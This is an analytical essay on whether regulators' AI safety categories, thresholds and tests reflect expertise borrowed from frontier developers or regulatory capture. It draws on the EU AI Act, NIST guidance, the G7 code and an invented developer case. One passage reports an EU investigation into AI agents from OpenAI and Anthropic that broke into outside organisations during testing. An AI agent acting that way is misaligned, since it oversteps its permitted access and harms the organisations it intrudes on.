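# How regulators use safety categories that AI developers set out first

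## The public rules and the company documents being compared

Frontier developers, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, are the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models. Since 2023 they have published documents that name the dangers they test their models for, the tests they run, and the level of ability at which they will add safeguards. Over the same years governments have issued rules, guidelines and test programmes for advanced AI that address much of the same subject matter, often in similar terms. Help with building a biological weapon, for example, appears as a danger in the companies' policies, in the code that accompanies the European Union's AI law, and in the remit of the US government's testing centre.

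How much of this did public bodies borrow, from whom, and what kind of borrowing was it? One explanation is expertise transfer: regulators adopted the developers' categories because the developers knew something true and useful that the regulators did not. The rival explanation is regulatory capture, in which regulation is steered away from the public interest and towards the interest of the regulated industry. The form most relevant here is capture of measurement, which works through the choice of what to measure and how, instead of through the strictness of the rule.

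### What the companies publish

A safety framework is a developer's published policy linking levels of model ability to tests and safeguards. In it, the developer promises that if a model turns out to have a certain dangerous ability, the company will put certain protections in place before going further. The stated level of ability is called a capability threshold. Anthropic published the first of these policies, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. OpenAI followed with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, and Google DeepMind with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024. All three companies have since revised their frameworks, so anyone comparing them with a public text has to specify the version. Anthropic loosely modelled its "AI Safety Levels" on the US government's biosafety levels for laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens, so there was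 some borrowing from the public side before regulators borrowed from the companies.

A system card is a developer's report on one model, published at or around the model's release. It describes the tests the company ran and their results. Google generally calls this a "model card". OpenAI issued a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, some months before any company had a safety framework. Thresholds are mostly in the frameworks, while the details of the tests are mostly in the cards.

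These documents were voluntary at first. Each company writes its own framework, can change it, and is the first to judge whether it has followed it. How much substance the frameworks had by mid-2025 is open to doubt. CSET (2025), a technology policy centre at Georgetown University, cited outside assessments which found that acceptable levels of risk were almost never defined, and that fewer than half of the firms reviewed reported substantive testing for capabilities linked to large-scale harms such as bioterrorism.

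A few texts combine features of public rules and company documents. Leading developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit that governments convened in Seoul in May 2024. According to *From Code to Compliance* (Soder and Prović, 2025), a policy brief from the European think tank interface, signatories pledged to test models before deployment, invest in safety research, and stop development if they could not guarantee safety. The commitments are voluntary and came without detailed guidance or any oversight mechanism. The G7 countries had already agreed on a code of conduct for advanced AI, also voluntary, through the Hiroshima Process.

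### The EU's AI Act and its Code of Practice

The EU AI Act is a binding law that came into force in August 2024. Its heaviest duties for general-purpose models apply to those with "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. According to the European Commission, the Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a count of the arithmetic steps in training. In July 2025 Soder and Prović estimated that about 33 models were above that line, while the drafters of the accompanying code expected it to cover 5 to 15 providers at any time. Soder and Prović call this a discrepancy, but the first figure is for models and the second is for companies, and one company may have several models above the line.

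Article 55 of the Act requires providers of these models to evaluate them, assess and mitigate systemic risks, track and report serious incidents, and keep the models secure against theft and intrusion. The wording is general and does not specify which risks providers must assess and mitigate, or how.

The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which the Commission released on 10 July 2025, supplies that detail. Thirteen independent experts led the drafting, which involved over 1,400 participants. Its Safety and Security chapter applies only to providers of systemic-risk models. Signing is voluntary, and the Commission insists that the Code adds no obligations to those in the Act. Signatories get a simpler way to show that they comply with the Act, because the regulator then concentrates on whether they are keeping to the Code. CSET calls this benefit a "presumption of conformity", a stronger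 phrase than the Commission uses, since the Commission refers only to demonstrating compliance. A company that refuses to sign, as Meta said it would, must still meet the duties in Article 55 and show in some other way that it does.

The Code requires two documents that have obvious counterparts on the company side. Each signatory must write a safety and security framework and, for each model, a model report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. Soder and Prović observe that the framework mirrors the policies OpenAI and Anthropic already had, with more specific requirements, such as setting risk thresholds in advance. The readership differs, however, because the model report goes to the AI Office, the Commission's body for supervising general-purpose AI, and companies need to publish only summaries, and only under limited conditions.

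The duties have applied since 2 August 2025, but the AI Office could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. The office can now demand documents and information (Article 91), evaluate a model and obtain access to it (Article 92), order corrective measures (Article 93) and impose fines (Article 101), according to *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (高, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai. WSGR Data Advisor (2026), a law firm's publication, gives the maximum fine as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply. An amendment to the Act, the Digital Omnibus, has postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems. While it was still being negotiated, Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* noted that the delay did not directly affect the office's enforcement powers.

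According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August 2026, with extra questions on Article 55 for providers of systemic-risk models. In October, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) reported an investigation of OpenAI and Anthropic, whose AI agents had broken into outside organisations. According to Constantin's account of that report in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026), both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient. Lawyers dispute whether the Act applies, since it exempts research and the incidents happened during testing. If the exemption applies, the Act does not cover the stage of a model's life when companies run many of the tests in their frameworks, and safety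 at that stage depends more on the companies' own policies.

Staffing also limits how much the office can measure for itself. Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, reports that its evaluation unit has 36 people. The think tank Pour Demain, whose report Lawfare cites, judged the projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 people for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) describes outside help from a Scientific Panel of 60 independent experts and a lead scientific adviser from Oxford, who supports the office's testing work.

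### NIST's guidance

The United States has no federal counterpart to Article 55. Its main public texts on AI risk come from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a measurement and standards agency within the Department of Commerce. NIST released its AI Risk Management Framework on 26 January 2023, before any of the three companies had published a safety framework. It is meant for all kinds of organisations that design, build or use AI, and it sorts their work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. On 26 July 2024 NIST added a Generative AI Profile (AI 600-1), which covers risks particular to systems that generate text, images and other content, and proposes actions to address them. Both documents are non-binding guidance, and NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* page describes the framework as intended for voluntary use.

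NIST is now revising the framework. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House instructed NIST to remove references to misinformation, to diversity, equity and inclusion, and to climate change, as the agency records in the online edition of the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework (AI RMF 1.0)* (2023). An elected government, like a company, can change a public list of concerns, and here the White House did so openly.

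The vocabulary has also changed. An executive order of 29 September 2026 directed federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence", and NIST's *Super intelligence* page shows that the agency is replacing "AI" with the new term in its communications. The White House presented the order together with an industry accord. Robles (2026) reports in *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them at the presentation.

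### Government AI institutes

Government AI institutes test advanced models, but most cannot order a company to do anything. The UK's AI Security Institute, which opened in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, publishes guidelines and evaluates leading models, but Soder and Prović describe it as a technical partner to industry with no enforcement power. When they wrote, Britain had delayed the bill that might have regulated frontier AI.

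The US institute was called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) until the September order, and is now the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). It is part of NIST and works through voluntary agreements with developers. CDO Magazine's *Center for AI Standards and Innovation Expands Partnerships With Frontier AI Developers* (June 2026) reported new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI that allow the centre to test models before and after release. The centre's mission statement, on NIST's page *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, directs it to focus on "demonstrable risks", such as those in cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical weapons. Under the same statement, besides testing models, the centre is industry's main point of contact in the federal government and must guard against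 "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" of American technology by foreign governments.

A second, newer US testing arrangement is mostly secret. Executive Order 14409, of June 2026, directs national security agencies to build a classified process for benchmarking the cyber abilities of AI models. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) explains that a model that crosses a classified threshold becomes a "covered frontier model". The government then asks participating developers for access to it for up to 30 days before they release it to selected partners. The director of the National Security Agency both sets the standard and decides which models meet it. The Federation objects to giving one official both roles because no outsider could catch a mistake.

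The EU's AI Office is the exception among these bodies, because it can evaluate a model and also fine the company that made it.

| First published | Document | Side | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2023 | NIST, AI Risk Management Framework | Public | Voluntary guidance; revision in progress |
| March 2023 | OpenAI, GPT-4 system card | Company | Report on one model |
| September 2023 | Anthropic, Responsible Scaling Policy | Company | Company policy, with later versions |
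| October 2023 | G7, Hiroshima Process code of conduct | Public | Voluntary |
| December 2023 | OpenAI, Preparedness Framework (trial version) | Company | Company policy, with later versions |
| May 2024 | Google DeepMind, Frontier Safety Framework | Company | Company policy, with later versions |
| May 2024 | Frontier AI Safety Commitments, Seoul | Both | Voluntary pledge by companies |
| July 2024 | NIST, Generative AI Profile | Public | Voluntary guidance |
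| August 2024 (in force) | EU AI Act | Public | Binding; AI Office can enforce the general-purpose model rules since 2 August 2026 |
| July 2025 | EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Public | Voluntary; a way to show compliance with the Act |
| June 2026 | US Executive Order 14409 | Public | Directs federal agencies; developers take part by choice |

### Category, threshold and metric

A regulator can borrow three things from a company: a category of risk to worry about, a threshold for how much risk is too much, and a metric for telling whether that threshold has been reached. These three differ greatly in the case of help with biological weapons.

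A safety category identifies a danger to be assessed. Every signatory of the EU Code must assess four risks: loss of control, cyber offence, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons. When two bodies share a category, it commits them to little, because both can list biological weapons and still disagree on whether any existing model is dangerous.

In the April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the "High" level if it gives meaningful help to a novice, someone with only basic technical training, in creating a known biological or chemical threat. The "Critical" level above it includes models that enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. A rule that copied the "High" threshold would require safeguards a good deal sooner than one that copied only the "Critical" threshold, although both would cover the same risk category.

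Someone then has to test whether a model crosses the threshold. CSET lists three kinds of test that a provider might use under the Code. A benchmark is a fixed set of scored questions, for instance on laboratory procedure. In red teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help from the model. In a human uplift study, two groups attempt the same task, one with the model and one with only ordinary resources such as a search engine, and researchers attribute the difference in results to the model. These tests can point to different conclusions. A model might answer nearly every question on a virology benchmark correctly, while novices who consult it still fail in the laboratory because they struggle to handle the materials. Whoever chooses the test may therefore determine whether the safeguards apply, without changing the category or the threshold. Practice on uplift studies is still unsettled,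 and NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on CAISSI's draft guide to evaluating uplift.

Public rules treat categories, thresholds and metrics differently. The EU Code sets the categories but lets the provider set the thresholds, which it calls systemic risk tiers. These must be measurable, based on the model's capabilities and defined before the release decision. For metrics, the Code requires state-of-the-art evaluation but does not prescribe a single test. Under Executive Order 14409, the government sets both the threshold and the metric for cyber capability. Both are classified, so outsiders cannot check whether they resemble anything in a company's framework.

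## How to tell a transfer of expertise from capture

When a public rule and a company's policy contain the same category of risk, one may have come from the other, or both may have come from a common source. Even if regulators are shown to have borrowed the category from a company, the reason could be either expertise transfer or capture, because both start with AI companies knowing more about their models than regulators do. Scholars of regulation have studied both processes for decades, mostly in older industries such as railways, airlines and food.

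### Theories of capture

In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* that industries, as a rule, acquire regulation and shape it for their own benefit. (The article never uses the phrase "regulatory capture", as Carrigan and Coglianese point out in a chapter about it.) An industry can use the state's power to coerce, which no company has, to get cash subsidies, limits on new rivals, help against substitute products, and fixed prices. It usually prefers limits on rivals to subsidies, because subsidies would attract new companies to share the money. Voters seldom stop it, since each of them loses little and would need a lot of time and effort to follow and vote on every issue of this kind.

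Stigler tested the idea on the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railways wanted low limits, especially where their hauls were short and trucks competed with them most. Farmers who owned trucks wanted high limits, and the public had reason to fear damage to poor roads. Across 48 states, limits on four-wheel trucks were higher where farms had more trucks, railway hauls were longer and roads were better. These three factors accounted for about half of the variation. Industry interests therefore helped to predict the limits, but so did the condition of the roads, a public concern. The railways' influence was more directly visible in the rules of Texas and Louisiana, which allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railway station, but only 7,000 if it served two or more and so competed with the train.

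A list of AI risks gives a company none of Stigler's four benefits directly, although expensive tests could keep out smaller rivals. Later economists paid more attention to information. *Regulatory Capture* (Dal Bó, 2006) reviews their models, including a three-tier model of a legislature, an agency and a firm. The agency may learn something about the firm that the legislature cannot see, such as its true costs. If reporting this would cost the firm money, the firm gains from the agency's silence and can share that gain with officials, for instance by hiring them later. The legislature must then make honest reporting worth more to officials than silence, or reduce what the firm stands to gain. With AI, the hidden information could be a dangerous ability instead of a cost. But if the company runs the test itself, the agency may never learn of the ability, so the company would not need to reward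 officials for staying silent.

Dal Bó's review also gives a very broad definition of capture, as any process by which special interests affect state intervention. *Law Proofing the Future* (Dickinson, 2026) quotes this definition. Under it, every category that a regulator took from a company would count as capture, even if the category were accurate, so the definition cannot distinguish capture from a transfer of expertise.

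*Administrative Law, Filter Failure, and Information Capture* (Wagner 2010) describes a kind of capture in which participants overwhelm an agency with information. American agencies must consider the comments that outsiders file on a proposed rule, and a court may strike the rule down if the agency ignored a serious one. Wagner notes in a shorter version of the article that no provision of administrative law regulates how much information participants submit. They therefore have an incentive to file too much. Groups with small budgets cannot keep up and drop out, and the agency ends up working through the material with the industry's own experts. Technical terms that take a lot of background to understand have the same effect. This can happen even if all the material is true. For example, a company's safety category might prevail over a consumer group's because the company filed hundreds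 of pages of test results and the group filed a two-page letter.

The sociologist Lauren Edelman and colleagues proposed a different route in *The endogeneity of legal regulation* (1999). According to their theory of legal endogeneity, a vague law comes to mean whatever the organisations under it already do. First, a legislature bans something, such as discrimination at work, without specifying what employers must do about it. Employers respond with visible structures, such as internal grievance procedures. Lawyers and personnel managers recommend these procedures to other employers as the rational way to comply, whether or not anyone knows that they work. Courts repeatedly see the procedures used as a defence and begin to accept them. In two decisions in 1998, the US Supreme Court let employers rely on grievance procedures when defending themselves against some harassment claims. By then,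 employers had supplied much of the law's content. According to the summary of the theory in *Beyond Endogeneity* (2014), such structures tend to embody managerial and commercial values instead of the regulator's goals. The article also examines how much regulators contribute to the law's meaning.

AI law is vague in the way this process requires. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2025) points out that the EU AI Act and President Biden's executive order on AI often use words such as "robust" and "reliable" without specifying what they mean in practice. There is also some evidence of symbolic structures. For *Minimum Viable Ethics* (2024), Ahlawat, Winecoff and Mayer interviewed 26 people who worked on AI ethics at technology companies, and found that new procedures often failed to change the companies' products because ethics staff had no authority over those products. Staff had more success when they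 could present a change as regulatory compliance or quality control. However, the interviews covered ethics teams in general, not the teams that test frontier models for dangerous abilities. They also bear only on what companies do, and not on the other half of Edelman's theory, which is that public authorities defer to what companies do.

### The case for borrowing

Cary Coglianese and David Lazer made the main argument for relying on firms' knowledge in a 2003 article on management-based regulation. A regulator can tell firms which technology to use if the firms are alike and it knows a good solution. It can also limit the harmful result, such as the amount of a pollutant, if it can measure that result. Where firms differ and results are hard to measure, Coglianese and Lazer recommend requiring each firm to study its own hazards and plan its own controls. Under food safety rules, for example,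 a processor identifies where contamination could enter its production line, decides how to control it and keeps records for inspectors. The firm does the planning because it knows its own operations best, but somebody has to check its work because it may plan badly or fail to carry out its plan.

In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite describe enforced self-regulation, in which each company writes its own rules and the agency approves them or sends them back. The company's compliance staff check day to day that the rules are followed, while the agency audits those staff and can punish the company for breaking its own rules. To guard against capture, Ayres and Braithwaite wanted public interest groups to see the same information as the agency and take part in the negotiations.

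The EU Code resembles both schemes, since it requires each developer to write a safety framework and lets it set the thresholds. In both theories, however, the state has already decided which harm to prevent. A meat processor knows better than an inspector where bacteria get into its sausages, but the state decides that food poisoning must be prevented. A developer that supplies the risk categories as well as the controls has a larger role than either theory describes.

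Recent writers on AI extend the argument from knowledge. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety*, Clark and Hadfield (2020) argue that public regulators move much more slowly than AI and lack the money to keep up, and propose that private regulators do part of the work. Clark was at OpenAI at the time. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) lists seven safeguards for which Ball thinks only a frontier developer could take primary responsibility. They include protecting models against attempts to bypass their safety training, monitoring use for illicit requests, and giving models to the government for testing before release. The list is a good reason to think developers must do this work, but it does not establish that they should decide what counts as a dangerous result. When a developer gives the government a model, the government can do the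 measuring.

### What counts as proof

In *Preventing Regulatory Capture*, Carpenter and Moss (2014) define capture as a process in which an industry, through its own intent and action, consistently or repeatedly directs regulation away from the public interest and towards its own. Anyone who alleges capture should therefore state what the public interest was, specifically enough that others could prove them wrong. They should also show that policy shifted away from that interest and towards the industry's, and that the industry intended the shift and acted effectively enough to have plausibly caused an appreciable part of it.

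Agreement between a rule and an industry's wishes is far from enough to show capture. *Detecting and Measuring Capture*, a chapter in the same book, notes that several generations of research have found such correlations, but scholars still have great difficulty demonstrating capture. A rule that serves the public may incidentally help an industry. Almost every rule also benefits somebody, so a researcher who looks for winners will find some.

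Documents can also be misleading evidence of capture. In 1892 Richard Olney, a corporate lawyer, advised a railway president not to seek repeal of the act that had created the Interstate Commerce Commission, because the commission would eventually adopt the railways' view. Scholars have cited the letter ever since as evidence that the railways captured the commission. Carpenter and Moss reply that it shows only what one interested observer predicted. They are nearly as strict about the Civil Aeronautics Board, which by Stigler's account had not allowed a single new trunk airline since 1938. They consider it probably the closest thing to a proven case of capture, but still find proof of the industry's role elusive.

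They treat capture as a matter of degree. In weak capture, an industry reduces the benefit of a rule, but the public is still better off than with no rule. They also describe "corrosive" capture, in which firms make regulation less strict or less costly than the public interest requires. The suspicion about AI measurement is closer to corrosive capture than to Stigler's barriers to rivals, because a company gains if the official test rarely classifies its models as dangerous.

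The requirement of intent is hard to meet when a company influences regulators through the categories they use. A company that wants a lower fine has to ask for it, and the request may leave evidence, such as a letter or a meeting, but ideas can spread without a request. Engstrom (2013) contrasts the older, material theories of capture with "cognitive" or "cultural" capture, in which an industry somehow gets regulators to think as it does. An official who has spent years among company researchers may list the same risks they do and regard the list as common sense. *Both eyes open* (2023), a study of incentives for private AI regulators, warns that a shared pool of staff can produce groupthink about what the risks are.

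Carpenter and Moss acknowledge that their standard may miss real cases, and that cultural capture is hard to prove. They apply the standard to cultural capture anyway because they think false diagnoses are far more common. This seems right as a matter of definition. If nobody in the industry sought the result, the regulator may still have adopted a bad measure, but "dependence" or "shared error" describes that better than "capture". Still, failing to prove capture does not establish a transfer of expertise. That requires evidence that the developer's claim was true and that the regulator did not already know it. Many cases will remain unproven either way, but drafting leaves some traces, which researchers have looked for in interviews with AI policy experts and in public comments.

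### Recent arguments about AI

Much recent writing on capture in AI shows that it is plausible. In Dickinson's summary, Metcalf (2025) points to fast innovation, regulators who know less than companies, and resources concentrated in a few firms, conditions that would make it easy for companies to capture a regulator. But a regulator who knows less also has more to learn, so the same conditions make honest borrowing more likely.

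Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, describe how capture might work. They borrow a distinction from the legal scholar Tim Wu between technology that helps a company avoid existing law and efforts to change future law, and put safety evaluations in the second group. In their account, companies make two claims that support each other. The first is that evaluations are rigorous, so the public can rely on voluntary commitments that depend on them. The second is that the science of evaluation is young, so governments should fund more of it and hold off on binding rules. More research then makes the evaluations look more rigorous, which strengthens the first claim.

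Yew and Judge's evidence for this consists of company statements. In 2023 OpenAI told the US government that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent" and encouraged it to help that science mature. In 2024 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote of a California bill that the early state of the science was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". These statements show what the companies wanted, but not that a regulator gave way because of them or that the companies were wrong about the science. Yew and Judge say that they do not argue that the techniques are necessarily ineffective. They also report that Google asked the EU in 2021 to put open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final Act exempts it, with exceptions. This is suggestive, but many programmers and universities with no stake in Google's profits could have wanted the same exemption. Carpenter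 and Moss consider this kind of match between a company's request and a rule insufficient to show capture.

Gupta and Reddie (2026) argue in *The LLM Mirage* that a threshold based on computing power, such as the 10^26 operations in Biden's order, rests on a theory of what the danger is and gives influence to the few firms that own large computing facilities. They have good evidence that the measure misses some dangers. The Ukrainian military, for example, uses models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models. Their evidence of capture is thinner, because they rely on earlier scholarship about measurement and do not show that any firm sought the threshold. They also report that officials had their own reason to like computing power, which was that they could count chips and license shipments.

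The most formal argument is in Esposito and Zhang (2026), *The Benchmark Ceiling*. They write a model's benchmark score as s = q + ξ + ε/B, where q is the model's true quality, ξ is systematic bias, ε is random error and B is the validity of the benchmark. As B falls, the random error grows and the score becomes a less reliable measure of quality. Each question has a weight, ω. A firm can spend effort ℓ on influencing the designers, which changes the weight to ω + λℓa, where λ is how open the designers are to influence and a indicates whether the question favours the firm. The firm weighs this effort against a reward that depends on its score. Esposito and Zhang conclude that firms will try harder to influence a benchmark when more depends on the score and when the designers are easier to influence. They regard leaving a question out, which is equivalent to setting its weight to zero, as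 the more important form of capture in practice.

This derivation has a gap. In the equations, the weights affect the validity B but not the bias ξ, so nothing makes a favourable question raise the firm's own score. The conclusion is plausible without the equations, but no data in the paper test it. Esposito and Zhang's data come from micro1, a platform that hires professionals for AI training and evaluation. Pay premiums there were about 28 percentage points higher for the hardest quarter of tasks than for the easiest quarter, which suggests that people who can write difficult tests are scarce. If so, a regulator has a reason other than capture to use the developers' tests, but will also find them harder to check.

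### Five tests

None of these works settles whether a particular category entered a rule through expertise or capture, but the two explanations have different implications that outsiders can often check.

| Question | Expected after a transfer of expertise | Expected after capture |
|---|---|---|
| Who wrote the words first? | Developers, in technical work that predates plans for the rule | Developers, in lobbying papers or comments on the rule |
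| Did the regulator add costly elements? | Yes, including some that the developers opposed | No, or only costs that fall mainly on rivals |
| Had independent experts reached the same category? | Yes | No, or they had defined it more widely |
| Can the regulator check or override the developer's measurement? | Yes, in practice as well as in law | No, the company's result stands |
| Who gains from what is left out? | Nobody consistently, since gaps follow weak evidence | The developers whose products the gap spares |

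Who wrote a category first is the easiest of these signs to establish but the least informative on its own, because the developer writes first in both a transfer of expertise and capture. If the official text is older, neither explanation applies. When and why the developer wrote the definition helps distinguish the two. A company that wrote it to run its own tests, before anyone proposed a rule, had less reason to skew it than a company commenting on a draft rule. It may still have had some reason, since a company may publish a policy in the hope of forestalling a law.

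Added costs are evidence against capture because they are hard to explain if the industry controlled the text. Under Edelman's theory, by contrast, we would expect a rule to require what companies already do. But Stigler's work suggests that an established firm may welcome a cost that it can afford and a newcomer cannot. The relevant costs are therefore those that fall on the developers who supplied the category.

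Agreement among independent experts is the best evidence that a category is valid. It also helps define the public interest, which Carpenter and Moss's first requirement says must be stated. But funding from developers can weaken experts' independence. Yew and Judge note that Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help to pay for the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers. An expert body's agreement is stronger evidence if it reached its view before the developer published, or without the developer's money.

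A regulator can have the legal power to check models without being able to do it well. The EU's AI Office, for example, is allowed to evaluate models itself but has only a small staff to do it. Secrecy about test questions is not a bad sign in itself. According to Esposito and Zhang, publishing questions that are still in use ruins the test, because developers can train their models on them, but openness about who wrote the questions and how improves the test. A regulator that can see the questions and run them on the model is well placed to check it, even if the public cannot see the questions.

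Capture of measurement is most likely to appear in omissions, but it is also easiest to wrongly suspect there, because every omission benefits someone. An omission is meaningful evidence of capture if independent experts had asked for the missing element, including it would have burdened the developers, and someone removed it from an earlier draft. The regulator may also have had an ordinary reason for the omission, such as another law that already covers the harm.

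The questions about added costs, independent experts and omissions help show whether a rule moved away from the public interest, and those about authorship and checking help show whether the industry was able to cause the move. The answers don't prove intent. That proof has to come from letters, drafts or testimony.

### An invented case

Suppose a developer, Corvane, publishes a safety framework with a new risk category, "laboratory automation misuse", meaning that a model runs automated laboratory equipment to make a dangerous substance. Corvane measures this risk with 200 multiple-choice questions and adds safeguards if a model gets 80% right. Two years later, a government agency issues a guideline with the same category and test. The guideline applies only when a model operates the equipment "without human assistance".

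Corvane set out its category well before the agency announced that it would write a guideline. The words "without human assistance" are not in Corvane's framework and first appear in a comment that Corvane filed on the agency's draft. The category therefore looks like technical work that the agency adopted, but the limit those words place on it looks like lobbying.

The agency also added an expensive requirement that developers report any attempted misuse to equipment makers within three days. Corvane objected because it would need staff on call, and an agency under Corvane's control would be unlikely to have insisted. But the agency's rules on the test and the 80% threshold required only what Corvane was already doing.

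A university biosafety committee with no funding from AI companies warned about automated laboratories a year before Corvane's framework came out. This early warning strongly supports the category. For measurement, the committee recommended watching technicians attempt a task with a model's help, which differs from the framework's approach.

The agency can ask Corvane for its test results, but it has no test questions of its own, no laboratory and no access to a version of the model without safeguards. If Corvane reports a result of 74%, the agency has to accept it because it has no way to check.

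The last question is who gains from leaving out human assistance. Corvane's main product is an assistant for laboratory technicians. In a trial by the biosafety committee, the model completed 3 of 20 tasks alone and 14 of 20 with a technician. Only the result without a technician matters under the guideline, so Corvane can sell its assistant without further safeguards.

The answers suggest that the agency was right to borrow the category, and that it depends on Corvane for the metric. The limit to unassisted use is the suspicious part, because Corvane supplied the wording, it moves the rule towards Corvane's interest, and independent experts opposed it. But there is still no evidence of intent. Corvane's staff may have believed that trials with technicians were too variable to support a threshold, and the agency may have agreed after looking at the data. An internal memo proposing the wording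 in order to keep the assistant out of the guideline would come close to meeting Carpenter and Moss's standard for capture. If the committee had repeated its trial several times with wildly different results, and the agency's files showed that it chose the narrower wording for that reason, that would be evidence against capture.

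## Comparing texts: how one list of risks reached EU law

Four texts published between July 2023 and July 2025 contain versions of the same list of dangers for AI developers to test for. The list began as part of a promise by seven American companies and became the four risk categories that providers of systemic-risk models must assess if they sign the EU Code of Practice. The wording gives good clues about which earlier text each group of drafters worked from, partly because one group dropped a comma and the next copied the mistake.

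### From seven companies to the G7

On 21 July 2023 the White House announced voluntary commitments by Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* lists eight of them. In the first, the companies agree to have both their own staff and outsiders red-team every major new model that is more powerful than those already on the market. They promise to "give significant attention" to five areas: biological, chemical and radiological weapons; cyber capabilities; the effects of connecting a model to tools and other systems; models that copy themselves; and societal risks such as bias.

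These categories have no thresholds or metrics. On the day of the announcement, Axios' *White House gets AI firms to take safety pledge* noted that there seemed to be no benchmarks for judging whether the companies had kept their commitments.

The following week, Biden's secretaries of state and commerce, Blinken and Raimondo, announced in *To shape the future of AI, we must act quickly* that the United States would work through the G7 to "expand and internationalise" the White House commitments. The G7 published its *Hiroshima Process International Code of Conduct for Organizations Developing Advanced AI Systems* on 30 October 2023. The code lists seven risks, and the first five match the White House's five in the same order.

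| | White House, July 2023 | G7 code, October 2023 | Recital 110, AI Act, 2024 | Code of Practice, Appendix 1.4, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Types of weapon | "Bio, chemical, and radiological" | Adds nuclear | Same four types | Same four types |
| Effect of AI | "lower barriers to entry" | "lower barriers to entry" | "barriers to entry can be lowered" | "significantly lowering the barriers to entry" |
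| Stages of weapons work | "development, design, acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | "development, design acquisition, or use" | "design, development, acquisition, release, distribution, and use" |
| Cyber | "vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use" | Same words | Same words | "automated vulnerability discovery, exploit generation, operational use" |
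| Tools | "control physical systems" | Adds "interfere with critical infrastructure" | Same as G7 | No separate item; critical infrastructure appears under cyber offence |
| Self-copying | "make copies of themselves" | Adds "training other models" | Same as G7 | Part of loss of control |
| Bias | "bias and discrimination" | "harmful bias and discrimination" | "harmful bias and discrimination" | No separate item |
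| Disinformation | Not on the list | "the facilitation of disinformation" | "the facilitation of disinformation" | Harmful manipulation |
| Chain reactions | Not on the list | "could lead to a chain reaction" | "could lead to a chain reaction" | No separate item |

The G7 code and the White House document attach the same 21-word aside to the cyber item in their lists of AI risks. Both add that these abilities "could also have useful defensive applications", so a developer may have good reason to build them in. Two groups of drafters might each list weapons and hacking, but they would hardly both write this aside by chance. The G7 code also uses the language of commitments in places where it doesn't fit. Most of the code sets out what organisations "should" do, because nobody had promised anything yet, but around the list of risks it switches to "organizations commit to devote attention" and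 "organizations making these commitments". Those phrases belong in the White House document, in which seven companies were making commitments. The two texts also share long runs of wording on insider threats, prizes for people who report weaknesses, and labels for AI-generated content.

The G7 drafters added nuclear weapons, non-state actors, interference with critical infrastructure, and models that train other models to the list. They extended the item on bias to cover breaches of privacy and data protection law. They also wrote two new items, one on threats to democratic values and human rights, and one on an event that sets off a chain reaction and harms a whole city or community. But they weakened the duty by asking organisations to "devote attention" to the risks only "as appropriate".

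Section 2's test of added costs is inconclusive here. A longer list in a voluntary code costs a developer very little, so the additions are weak evidence that governments resisted the industry. Inflection AI, one of the seven companies, endorsed the code the day it was released, in *We welcome the G7 Hiroshima Code of Conduct*.

### The missing comma

EU laws open with numbered paragraphs called recitals, which explain the law's purpose. Recitals create no duties, but officials and courts use them to interpret the articles that do. The AI Act explains systemic risk in Recital 110. The recital includes a list of risks that "international approaches have so far identified", but it does not name those approaches.

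The White House text lists four stages of work on a weapon: "development, design, acquisition, or use". The G7 code has no comma after "design", which leaves the unclear phrase "design acquisition", and Recital 110 has the same error. People who work out which old manuscript was copied from which rely on shared mistakes like this, because a mistake usually comes from an earlier copy, while a correct phrase can come from anywhere. Unless the recital's drafters happened to drop the same comma themselves, they must have used the G7 code, or something based on it, rather than the White House text. A second copy of the G7 code, in a public archive of AI policy documents, also lacks the comma, so the error is not confined to one file.

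The comma alone could be a coincidence, but two other details also link the recital to the G7 code. Both texts refer to effects on "an entire domain activity", probably a mistake for "domain of activity". And according to the G7 code, AI can lower barriers to entry "including for non-state actors, for weapons development". The recital has only "including for weapons development", which is odd because weapons development is the subject of the item, not an example of it. Deleting "non-state actors, for" from the G7 phrase produces exactly the recital's wording.

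The recital's cyber item contains an error that is not in the G7 code. The code refers to "the ways in which systems can enable vulnerability discovery". The recital puts this in the passive and omits "which", so it reads "the ways in vulnerability discovery, exploitation, or operational use can be enabled".

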